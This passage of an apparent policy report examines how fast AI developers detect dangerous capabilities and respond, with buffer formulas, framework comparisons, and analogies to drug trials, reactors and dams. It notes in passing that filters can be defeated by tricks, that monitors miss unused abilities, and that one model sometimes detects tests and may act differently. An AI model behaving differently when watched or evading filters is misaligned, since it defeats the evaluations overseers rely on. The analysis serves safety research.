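Safeguards may also fail without anyone noticing, which reopens a lag the developer thought it had closed. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the AI filters Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse, and ai.rud.is notes that the company had not noticed it earlier. A developer that measures its lag only up to the day it switches a safeguard on will miss cases like this.

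### Claude Opus 4 and acting before the answer

Anthropic had handled a different threshold much faster the year before. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which no earlier model had needed. These protections are for models that might significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its previous models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it activated the protections before establishing whether the model had the capability, and continued to study the question after the release.

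Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to use stronger protections unless it could make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic could therefore apply the protections before it had finished deciding whether a model needed them. They included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. They were ready on the day of release because Anthropic had begun building them well before it had a model that might need them.

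Acting early also had a fairly small downside. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company had spent more on security than it needed to and its filters had blocked some harmless questions. A precautionary response to the acceleration threshold would have a larger downside, since it could mean slowing the company's own research while rivals continued. This may partly explain why Anthropic took longer in 2026, although the evidence was also much harder to interpret.

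Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that weapons misuse would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee. That argument is sensible for this threat, but the change also shows that a developer can shorten the last stage by changing the standard its safeguards have to meet. Anyone recording the lag should therefore record changes to the standard too.

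### Which stages can be shortened

Waiting is the easiest part of the lag to shorten, because a developer can run automated tests on versions of a model while it is still training. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) recommends measuring software progress (better algorithms, data and ways of using models) every two months. It adds that developers may need to test more often when progress is faster. The extra tests have to use few resources, or they will displace the more careful ones, as happened at Anthropic.

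More staff and computers can speed up an evaluation, but only to a point. A test of whether a model can work on its own for a week may take most of a week. Trials that compare people working with and without AI last as long as the participants need to finish their tasks.

Developers can draw out a model's hidden abilities sooner by putting in more effort and giving outside testers early access. They can't know that they have found everything, so no deadline for this stage is fully reliable. The safety margin should therefore allow for abilities they may have missed.

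A developer can decide almost immediately if it has agreed in advance to act when it can't rule out a danger. Proving that progress has accelerated takes longer, because the progress has to build up before anyone can measure it. Forethought's early-warning sign requires three years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, within 18 months. The long window makes a fluke less likely, but if the pace doubled overnight, the sign would take 18 months to appear. Forethought would accept one year's worth of progress in six months if AI is highly likely to be the cause. It also wants developers to pause at least temporarily while they investigate, so that the investigation doesn't add to the lag.

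A developer can shorten the lag considerably by testing more often and deciding faster, even if the tests themselves take just as long. Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs two weeks for the tests and then spends 25 days deciding, as OpenAI did with Astra. On average, about 130 days pass from when an ability appears to when the developer decides. If it tests every month and acts as soon as it can't rule out the danger, the average falls to about 29 days. Neither figure accounts for abilities that the tests miss or the time needed to build safeguards.

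Building safeguards is the hardest stage to shorten. A developer can hire more engineers, but new security systems still take time to install, test and repair. It can start earlier, as Anthropic did before Opus 4, but it then has to forecast when its models will reach the threshold. If the forecast is wrong and the safeguards aren't ready, the only quick response is to stop.

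## Sizing safety buffers and evaluation intervals

Stopping is a safe response only if it begins early enough. A safety buffer is the margin between the test result at which a developer acts and the capability threshold. An evaluation interval is the most scaling or time allowed between rounds of dangerous-capability tests. The two have to be set together because a developer that tests rarely can make large capability gains before its next test.

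### The original numbers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set both a safety buffer and an evaluation interval. Anthropic promised to test its models for the next level of danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning a model that barely triggered a warning in the tests would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous threshold.

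Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer had to be larger than its fourfold testing interval because a model that falls just short of triggering one test may have four times as much effective compute by the next. Anthropic wanted the remaining factor of 1.5 so that training could safely continue while the tests were running. It didn't explain why it chose four and six.

If a test was triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them. Otherwise it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the buffer failed and a model had already passed the threshold during training, staff would immediately lock down its weights, and senior people including the chief executive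 would decide whether to delete them.

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 required tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI relied on forecasts to get enough lead time for its safeguards. In one of the framework's scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and now project that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would then stop training that model until it had sufficient safeguards, even though no model had yet reached that level.

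Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but did not specify its size. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that they typically required testing during training and both before and after deployment.

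### From numbers to judgement

Anthropic kept the sixfold buffer for thirteen months. When it reviewed the first year, it found that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Establishing a buffer requires knowing how fast a dangerous skill improves with scale. Anthropic couldn't predict this with confidence using its existing techniques, so it relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need proper predictions later.

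In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, doubled the time limit to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. Its current policy requires scheduled risk reports instead. A newly released model needs a separate analysis if it is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already publicly analysed.

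Other developers also rely on judgement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. It treats one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

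Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) choose their own trigger points for lighter tests over a model's life, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. Their safety margins must allow for later improvements, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. They must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

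| Framework | When tests or reports are due | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | 6× |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every 2× in effective compute, and after major breakthroughs | No figure; forecasts give lead time |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute and every 3 months | "Adequate" |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Every 4× in effective compute or 6 months | Informal estimates |
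| EU Code, 2025 | At trigger points the developer chooses | "Appropriate" |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Before deployment, and possibly at other stages | "Appropriate" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | No figure |

None of these rules limits speed. If a developer's effective compute grows twice as fast, a compute-based interval makes it test twice as often, but it can keep scaling at that pace until the next test is due. Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to taking speed into account, suggesting that higher levels of danger might call for a test at every doubling of effective compute and a larger buffer that allowed for the pace of progress in later training.

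In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That would add a check at a particular stage, but it would not limit how fast a developer could proceed after passing it.

### A rule for the buffer

The size of the buffer should depend on how far a model can climb before anyone stops it. On a capability index, the rule is

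B = v(T + L) + m,

where B is the buffer, v the speed in points a year, T the evaluation interval in years, L the response lag in years and m the most by which a test may underrate a model. The full response lag includes the wait for the next test. T already covers that wait, so L here is only the time from when a test falls due until safeguards or a halt take effect.

The rule comes from the worst case. Suppose a model is almost m points above the trigger, but its test score is m points too low, so nobody acts. It gains vT points before the next test. Its score is then above the trigger, but it gains another vL points while people run the test, argue about the result and respond. By then it is almost v(T + L) + m points above the trigger, so the trigger has to be that far below the threshold.

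A developer that tests every three months, with a three-month lag and an error of 3 points, needs a buffer that covers six months of gains plus the error. If it gains 14 points a year, the buffer is 14 × 0.5 + 3 = 10 points, so it has to act at 190 when the threshold is 200. At 28 points a year, the buffer is 17 points and the developer has to act at 183.

Anthropic's delays would require a much larger buffer. Its index has been rising by about 29 points a year, its risk reports may be six months apart, and 138 days passed between the coverage date of its August report and its new measures. With the same error of 3 points, the buffer would be about 28 points, which is more than the 26 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on Epoch's public index. A company is unlikely to stop that far below a threshold, so it would have to respond faster or slow down.

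A developer can also stop improving its models whenever a test is due, and wait for the result and any safeguards. L then drops out of the formula, and the buffer at 14 points a year falls from 10 points to 6.5. If the tests take two weeks each quarter and find nothing, the pauses take up about 15% of development time.

### From a buffer to a speed limit

The same rule gives the highest safe speed for a given buffer:

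v = (B − m) / (T + L).

The table shows this speed in points a year, again with an error of 3 points.

| Buffer | Interval plus lag of 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 42 | 14 | 7 |
| 17 points | 84 | 28 | 14 |

So a fixed buffer implies a speed limit, although none of the frameworks above includes an explicit one. A regulator could set the buffer and let developers advance faster if they test and respond faster. With a 10-point buffer, a company that cut its total delay from six months to two could advance three times as fast.

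The danger is that companies would rush their tests. Suppose a developer cuts its total delay from six months to four, but rushing increases the tests' maximum error from 3 points to 6. Its safe speed would then fall from 14 points a year to 12.

In 2024, Anthropic doubled its time limit between tests from three months to six to make room for better tests. The best non-reasoning models were then gaining about 6 points a year, so the extra three months added 1.5 points to the necessary buffer. Better tests could plausibly have reduced the error by that much. At 29 points a year, three extra months add more than 7 points, which better tests are much less likely to offset.

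### The same rule in effective compute

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so its buffer is a factor rather than a number of points. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, a k-fold rise takes 12 × ln k / ln G months. The table applies this formula to the three original intervals at tenfold annual growth, which is close to the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example, and at thirtyfold. Only Anthropic adopted a sixfold buffer, but the table uses one for all three companies to make the intervals easier to compare.

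| Interval | Months to the next test, 10× a year | Months left to respond, 10× a year | Months to the next test, 30× a year | Months left to respond, 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 3.6 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 7.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 9.3 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |

When evaluation intervals are measured in compute, tests come sooner if compute grows faster. But faster growth doesn't shorten the time people need to run tests or build safeguards. With Anthropic's fourfold interval, leaving three months to respond would have required a buffer of about 7× if compute grew tenfold a year, and more than 9× if it grew thirtyfold.

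Anthropic's three-month limit between tests protected its safety buffer more than the rule requiring a test after each fourfold increase in effective compute. At tenfold annual growth, effective compute rises only 1.8-fold in three months, so the three-month limit would have required a test long before the fourfold rule did. A sixfold buffer would then have left 6.3 months to respond, or 3.3 months at thirtyfold annual growth. If Anthropic had kept that buffer under the six-month limit of 2024, it would have had 3.3 months at tenfold growth and 1.4 months at thirtyfold growth.

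For these times to be accurate, the company must also measure its effective compute correctly. If the true figure is 1.5 times the estimate, the 2.1 months in the table falls to zero.

### Slowing down in proportion to the distance

Under a fixed buffer, a developer may go at full speed up to the trigger and must then stop. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, offers a more gradual approach based on control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s. In adaptive cruise control, an early application, a car may close a wide gap to the car ahead quickly but has to slow down as the gap narrows.

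Applied to AI, the rule would be that a developer's speed may not exceed a fixed share of the remaining distance to the line. If D is the distance and k the share, D may shrink no faster than kD, so after time t it is at least

D₀e^(−kt),

where D₀ is the distance at the start. This is always above zero, so the developer never crosses the line. This is an illustration, and no developer has such a rule in its policy.

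Suppose the threshold is 80 points and a developer may close at most 10% of the remaining gap each month. At 50 points, the developer may gain up to 3 points a month. That limit falls to 1 point a month at 70 and half a point at 75.

A lag makes the rule less safe because the developer sets its speed using an old, larger distance. Let k be the share of the measured distance that the developer may cover per unit of time, and suppose the actual distance shrinks at a steady rate s. A time L ago, the distance was larger by a factor of e^(sL), so s = ke^(sL), or k = se^(−sL). This means k can be at most 1/(eL), which occurs when s = 1/L. If k is larger, no steady approach is possible, and the developer eventually crosses the line. For a three-month lag, the highest safe share is about 12% a month.

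The table shows the developer's level when it always moves as fast as the rule allows. When there is a lag, the developer uses its starting level as the reading for the first three months.

| Month | 10% a month, no lag | 10% a month, 3-month lag | 25% a month, 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| 6 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 86.6 |
| 9 | 67.8 | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| 12 | 71.0 | 74.9 | 87.6 |

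At 25%, the developer crosses the line after a little over four months and only stops more than 7 points above it.

Even 12% is too high in practice, because the formula is for continuous readings. With quarterly tests and a three-month lag, a reading may be six months old, which halves the highest safe share to about 6% a month. The developer should also subtract the measurement error from the distance before calculating its permitted speed. And it shouldn't already be moving quickly towards the threshold when the rule takes effect, since it would then advance further during the lag than the formula allows.

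The rule has little effect far from the threshold. A limit of 12% of the remaining distance per month wouldn't slow a developer gaining 29 points a year on a capability index until it was about 20 points from the threshold, or one gaining 14 points a year until it was less than 10 points away. At 6% a month, these distances double.

The developer never reaches the threshold, even if it has excellent safeguards. Someone therefore has to raise the threshold once the safeguards for the next level are ready. This immediately increases the allowed speed, so a developer that wants to go faster has a reason to build safeguards early.

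### Sudden jumps

Both rules assume that capability rises fairly smoothly. In mid-2024, a regulator using the rate of 6 points a year, with the same interval, lag and error as before, would have set a buffer of 6 points. OpenAI's next big step, from GPT-4o to o1, was a gain of 14 points on Epoch's public index. If GPT-4o had been just below the trigger, o1 would have been about 8 points past the threshold.

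The compute-based rule might have missed this step. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute by a model's loss on a test set, and the two OpenAI models had the same pretraining loss. By that measure effective compute had not grown, so only the three-month limit would have required a test.

To cover such a jump, the buffer needs another term for the largest step the regulator wants to guard against. Adding 14 points to the standard case of 10 gives 24. That is somewhat too cautious, because the formula already counts the part of the step that was ordinary progress, but the next jump could be larger than the last.

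Dangerous abilities can also change quickly from one model to the next. Before Astra, OpenAI had rated its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. That rating showed the models were dangerous, but not how close the next one would come to Critical.

Some jumps in test scores come partly from how the test is scored. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes 12% of attacks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A test that scores only complete attacks shows a sudden leap, while one that scores each step shows steady progress and gives an earlier warning.

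Other jumps are real. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged abruptly during training. By one interpretation of their results, it developed fully over about a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability that grew as fast could go from absent to almost complete between tests spaced at fourfold increases in compute. Testing at every doubling would give at least one measurement partway through.

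OpenAI's 2023 scenario relies on forecasting to deal with jumps in capability. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz considered this reliance the biggest danger in the company's approach, because forecasts could fail in the most dangerous situations, when something discontinuous happens.

Smaller steps are a more reliable precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A speed limit could require smaller steps by capping how much more compute a developer may use than in its last tested run. The cap would not prevent a jump in capability caused by a new method.

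A faster response limits the damage after a jump in capabilities. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. A lag of an hour adds almost nothing to the safety buffer. However, monitors detect what a model does, so they can miss an ability it hasn't used.

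### A line nobody can place exactly

The calculations so far assume we know the threshold's score on the index. But a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level is defined by particular abilities, so someone has to estimate the index score at which a model gains them.

Suppose the best estimate of the line is 200, with a standard deviation of 5 points. To be 95% sure of acting before the true line, the developer has to allow for it being about 8 points lower than estimated, which raises the standard buffer from 10 points to 18. If the 3-point test error is also a 95% figure and is independent of the error in the estimated line, the two errors are unlikely to both be large at once, and a buffer of about 16 points is enough. At 14 points a year, 8 points is seven months of progress, so research that locates the line more precisely could save a developer a lot of waiting.

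The proportional rule needs the same allowance. A developer at 185 is 15 points from a line at 200 but only 7 from a line at 192. If the rule lets it close 6% of the remaining distance each month, moving the line from 200 to 192 lowers its speed limit from about 11 points a year to about 5.

OpenAI acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, which in effect lowers the trigger to the lowest level where the threshold might plausibly lie. This approach depends on tests that can still rule out a crossing. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it wanted. It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

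That duty is a small burden compared with a halt, so it does little harm if it comes too early. Anthropic's current policy leaves room for more steps of this kind, in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds would trigger less demanding safeguards. For a line at about 200, a developer might start testing monthly at 180, stop work during tests from 185 and halt at 190. However, the steps have to be further apart when progress is faster. At 29 points a year, a developer that still tests quarterly gains about 7 points between tests, so it could pass both 180 and 185 before anyone knew it had reached 180.

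## How drug trials, reactors, dams and air quality rules limit increases

Like AI developers, drug researchers and engineers have to approach levels whose effects nobody has seen. They raise the dose of a new drug, the power of a new reactor or the water level behind a new dam in stages, and written rules limit how far they may go before they stop and check. US air pollution law instead caps the total rise above a starting level.

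### Giving a new drug to people for the first time

In a first-in-human trial, researchers divide the participants into cohorts, small groups in which everyone on the drug gets the same dose. If one cohort does well, the next gets more. This is dose escalation, and the classic rules for it, mostly in cancer trials, are the 3+3 design:

1. Three patients take the drug at one dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed period, often three or four weeks.
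2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity (a side effect that the researchers defined beforehand as too severe), three new patients start on the next dose.
3. If exactly one has such a reaction, three more patients take the same dose. The dose goes up only if none of the new three reacts badly.
4. If two or more patients at one dose react badly, the escalation ends. Researchers usually take the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose.

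Suppose a dose would cause such a reaction in a share p of all patients. The chance that the trial moves on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

A dose that badly harms 10% of patients has a 91% chance of getting through. The chance is 49% for a dose that badly harms 30% and 17% for one that badly harms 50%. Because the groups are so small, the design depends on modest dose increases, so that a harmful dose that gets through isn't far above a tolerable one.

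A trial of TGN1412 in healthy volunteers changed European practice. The drug, an antibody that stimulates T cells (a type of immune cell), had shown no detectable toxic effects in preclinical models. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six men received the drug and two a placebo in London on 13 March 2006. Staff started the infusions 10 minutes apart, so the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. The earliest symptoms, severe headaches, took 50 to 90 minutes to appear, and by then most of the men had already had their infusions.

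All six volunteers were critically ill within 12 to 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. An outside laboratory analysed their blood 8 hours after infusion, so the doctors had no results while the crisis developed. Everyone survived, though two men needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

If staff had waited a day after dosing the first man before dosing anyone else, only one person would have been hurt. A limit on the size of dose increases would have made no difference, because the first dose caused the harm.

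A British expert group recommended that trials of this type give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. European guidance followed in 2007. Its current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), recommends the same precaution for the first dose in every cohort, unless the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has a clear scientific reason to do otherwise.

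The agency sets no universal step size. The sponsor must state in the trial's protocol the largest multiple by which the dose or exposure may rise from one cohort to the next. The steps should be smaller where harm increases steeply with the dose or where the estimates are uncertain. The sponsor should also consider how reliably doctors can spot side effects before they become serious or irreversible.

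Before the next cohort starts, the researchers must review what happened to the earlier ones, including problems that appeared after the last decision. The protocol names who decides whether to proceed, and the European Medicines Agency suggests considering independent experts. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same cohort have severe but less serious reactions. The sponsor may not repeat a dose that has triggered a stopping rule.

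A drug trial's protocol can allow researchers to take longer over a review if new data justify it. Shortening the review always requires a substantial amendment to the protocol, which goes to the regulator. This makes it easier to slow down than to speed up, and stops a team that is behind schedule from making up time by shortening reviews.

The 2017 revision drew on a second disaster, as the Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* reported. In January 2016, a volunteer in the French city of Rennes was hospitalized after several daily doses of the drug BIA 10-2474. Although the trial had raised its doses cohort by cohort, nobody acted on this warning before staff gave the other five in the group another dose the next morning. The first volunteer later died. Under the revision, sponsors should tell investigators and participants about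 a serious reaction before any further planned dose.

### Bringing a reactor up to power

A new nuclear plant has a known full power, so its staff can raise output in fixed fractions of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68, 2013) recommends hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power for pressurised-water reactors, the most common type. Designated people have to evaluate and approve the results at each hold point.

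The staff measure the reactor's heat output and recalibrate their instruments against it. They check for leaks, vibration and unexpected radioactivity, and extrapolate the safety margins to the next power level. Just before each increase, they reset the automatic shutdown to trip if power goes more than 20% beyond that next level, so the limit on a mistaken increase rises only as testing proceeds. They also order the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

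Early testing is worthwhile partly because a reactor that has run only briefly and at low power contains fewer radioactive products, which makes it easier to repair. Past schedules typically allowed at least three months for start-up testing after about nine months of earlier tests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants plants to justify anything much shorter.

The plant's own management approves each step. Government inspectors examine selected procedures and results and watch some of the tests, but this doesn't count as approval. The guide isn't binding, but regulations require a test programme, and a plant that departs from the guide has to show that its alternative also complies.

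A true speed limit also applies when the reactor first goes critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustains itself. The reactor's period, the time in which its power grows about 2.7-fold, should be no shorter than about 30 seconds. Even at that limit, power grows 7.4-fold in a minute and ten-million-fold in about eight minutes, so a cap on the growth rate can't replace the hold points.

The limit works because a small share of the neutrons in a reactor, fewer than 1%, emerge late, by seconds on average. As long as the chain reaction needs these late neutrons, power changes slowly enough for people and machines to control. If it can grow without them, power multiplies within milliseconds. This happened on 3 January 1961 at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, when an operator lifted the central control rod much too far by hand. The power reached thousands of times its design level in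 about four milliseconds, and all three operators died.

Engineers can also tell how close a reactor is to criticality. They place a neutron source in the reactor and count the neutrons that reach a detector. As the reactor approaches criticality, the count rises towards infinity, so one divided by the count falls towards zero. Suppose this inverse, set to 1 at the start, falls to 0.6 after staff add 20 units of fuel and to 0.4 after 30. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 50 units, which is the predicted point of criticality. Real plots curve, so the staff redraw the line after each step, and they decide beforehand what to do if the measurements differ from the prediction.

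### Filling the reservoir behind Teton Dam

The US Bureau of Reclamation built Teton Dam, a 305-foot earth embankment in Idaho. The first filling of a reservoir tests the dam and its foundation under the full weight of water. The Bureau's 1971 design instructions allowed the reservoir to be filled at any speed to a depth of about 165 feet, and by no more than 1 foot a day above that. The Bureau's director of design and construction later explained that this rate would leave time for repairs if problems developed.

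*Report to U.S. Department of the Interior and State of Idaho* (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976), the official inquiry into the dam's failure, describes how the Bureau departed from the limit. On 3 March 1976 the engineer in charge of construction asked permission to exceed it. A faster rise would let the Bureau fill the reservoir that season, test the turbines under more pressure, generate full power and open the lake to visitors in 1977, and would show how well the underground barrier against leaks worked. The engineer also warned that the spring flow might make it impossible to stay within 1 foot a day anyway.

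Headquarters raised the limit to 2 feet a day on 23 March, reasoning that 19 observation wells would give advance warning of unusual groundwater. The river then overtook the new limit as well:

| Period in 1976 | Permitted daily rise | Actual daily rise |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 April | 2 feet | 2.3 to 3.1 feet |
| 16 April to 10 May | 2 feet | 2.1 feet at most |
| 11 May to 5 June | 2 feet | 3.0 feet on average, 4.3 feet at the peak |

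The engineers couldn't slow the reservoir's rise because the dam's main outlet was unfinished. The small outlet could pass about 850 cubic feet a second, while the river brought in around 4,000 at its peak. The Bureau had known since 1971 that it would need the main outlet to control the filling from May onward. On 14 May the engineer reported that painting inside the outlet tunnel would last until at least 10 June, and asked for comments on flood control. Headquarters replied by letter on 4 June that the outlet need not open before then unless problems developed. The dam failed the next day, before the letter arrived.

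On the morning of 5 June, the leaking water turned muddy, a sign that it was eroding the dam from the inside. The crest collapsed around noon. Chadwick and colleagues attribute 14 deaths to the failure, while *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)*, a later case study, gives 11. Both put the damage at roughly $400 million.

The inquiry found that water had got through poorly sealed rock and eroded the dam's core of fine windblown soil. It did not blame the filling speed, and judged that slower filling would only have delayed a similar failure. If the Bureau had kept to 1 foot a day after the water passed 165 feet, the reservoir would have been about 58 feet lower on 5 June. It would have taken until early August to reach the level at which the dam failed.

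That extra time would have been useful only if someone had noticed the danger and been able to act on it. The inquiry found that the dam had too few instruments to keep the engineers fully informed. Water levels in the wells on the right side, where the dam failed, had risen rapidly after mid-May. The engineers didn't consider this an emergency and sent the readings by routine post to headquarters, where they arrived after the collapse.

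Even with both outlets open, the Bureau could have lowered the reservoir by only about a foot a day at that spring's flows, and the dam failed within hours of the muddy leak. A working outlet would probably not have saved it, though the case study concludes that less water might have rushed out. Eleven years earlier, engineers had saved the leaking Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming by lowering its reservoir through large outlets. Lowering water quickly also does damage. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Teton Dam History* records that the filling and sudden emptying of Teton's reservoir set off more than 200 landslides in the canyon above the dam.

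After the disaster, the Bureau pointed out that it had relaxed the filling limit at its reservoirs 36 times without any problem. In eight of those cases, the water rose faster than Teton's peak of 4.3 feet a day. This record suggests that the limit is often stricter than a sound dam needs. But even if the cases are comparable and independent, 36 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, which is far too high for a dam above a populated valley.

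### Capping how much dirtier clean air may get

The US Clean Air Act sets national standards for how much of each major pollutant the air may contain. In the early 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was willing to let states make clean air dirtier as long as it still met those standards. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court ruled that the Act did not permit this. Congress settled the dispute in 1977 by adding increments, which cap how far pollution may rise above a baseline, even where the air is well within the standards.

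Sulphur dioxide shows how the increments work. In 1977 the national health standard for a 24-hour average was 365 micrograms per cubic metre. Congress allowed these rises above the baseline:

| Area | Permitted rise in the 24-hour average |
|---|---|
| Class I: large national parks and wilderness areas | 5 micrograms |
| Class II: most other areas with clean air | 91 micrograms |
| Class III: areas where a state accepts more industry | 182 micrograms |

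In a Class II area with a baseline of 20, pollution could therefore rise to 111, less than a third of the standard. With a baseline of 300, it could rise only to 365, because the standard still applies.

A company that wants to build a large new source of pollution needs a permit, usually from the state. It has to use a computer model of how emissions spread to show that its plant and the others that count towards the increment will not exceed it in total. The result depends on the model and what counts as the baseline. In the early 2000s, EPA modelling indicated that sulphur dioxide in Theodore Roosevelt National Park in North Dakota had risen by more than the Class I increment. The state used different assumptions in its own modelling and found no violation.

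An increment limits the total rise but not how fast it happens. One power station could use up all 91 micrograms on its first day, and no further growth would be possible unless other plants cut their emissions. If regulators reset the baseline every year, the increment would limit the rise to 91 micrograms a year, but a company could still use the whole year's allowance at once. Similarly, letting a capability index rise 10 points above today's level would set a ceiling, and renewing that allowance each year would limit the annual gain without preventing a sudden jump.

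### What AI developers could copy

The conditions in which these rules operate differ a good deal:

| | How well people understand the harm | How long it takes to show | Whether a step can be undone | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Partly, from animals and similar drugs | Minutes to weeks or longer | Staff can stop dosing but often can't remove the drug | One sponsor |
| New reactor | Very well | Milliseconds to years | Control rods stop the chain reaction in seconds | One operator |
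| New reservoir | Well in general, less well at a given site | Hours to years | Slowly, if the outlets work | One owner |
| Sulphur dioxide | Well | Hours to years | Plants can cut emissions | Many companies under one permit system |
| Frontier AI | Poorly | Days to an unknown time | A developer can withdraw a model but not copied weights | Several rivals |

Small steps make sense for AI too, but the TGN1412 drug trial shows that a step that looks small can have large effects. A model trained by a new method may be more like a new drug than a higher dose of an old one. Its developer could therefore give one isolated team access before the rest of the company, even if the model scores only slightly higher on the index than its predecessor.

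How long that team should work alone depends on how long problems take to show. Suppose a failure takes 30 days to appear on average, with an equal chance each day. Two weeks of observation would reveal it 37% of the time, and 90 days would 95% of the time. Running a thousand copies of the model would help find rare failures, but not ones that need months to develop. A developer can find out in days whether a model can write an exploit, but Anthropic needed eleven months to notice the gap in its misuse filters, so an evaluation interval chosen for convenience won't suit both.

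Developers could also copy the practice of writing down a prediction before each step. If a new model scores well above the prediction on a dangerous-capability test, the developer has misunderstood something and has reason to pause, even if the score is still below the threshold. The developer also should not rely on a safeguard that nobody has tested against a model this capable.

Somebody also needs the authority to order a hold, and it shouldn't be the person whose schedule would suffer. At Teton, the engineer responsible for finishing the project asked to fill the reservoir faster, and headquarters agreed while the main outlet was still out of use. OpenAI had a similar conflict of interest when it judged its own safeguards for Astra. The European rule on review times would be easy to adapt so that a developer could extend a hold freely but would need an outsider's agreement to shorten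 one.

The means of slowing or stopping an increase must work before the increase begins. AI developers are better placed to stop than the engineers at Teton Dam were, because they can halt a training run or shut off a model on their own servers within minutes, provided nobody has copied the weights.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor's full power and a dam's height are known, but AI capability has no known maximum, so a regulator can't place hold points at a quarter, half and three quarters of the maximum. The regulator would have to attach them to capability thresholds, stages of training or, as in air quality rules, a baseline.

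AI researchers also have nothing like the neutron count that shows how far a reactor is from criticality. Recursive self-improvement might have a similar tipping point, where AI systems speed up their own development without the slower work of people. Engineers calculate a reactor's tipping point before they start it, but nobody can do this for AI research, where even estimates of the current speed-up are rough. A speed limit for AI therefore needs a larger safety margin than a reactor's 30-second period does.

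A reactor also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model that detects a test, as Fable 5.2 sometimes does, may behave differently during it. More observation time won't reveal a problem that appears only when a model doesn't detect that it is being checked, so a hold point for AI training would need tests the model can't easily identify.

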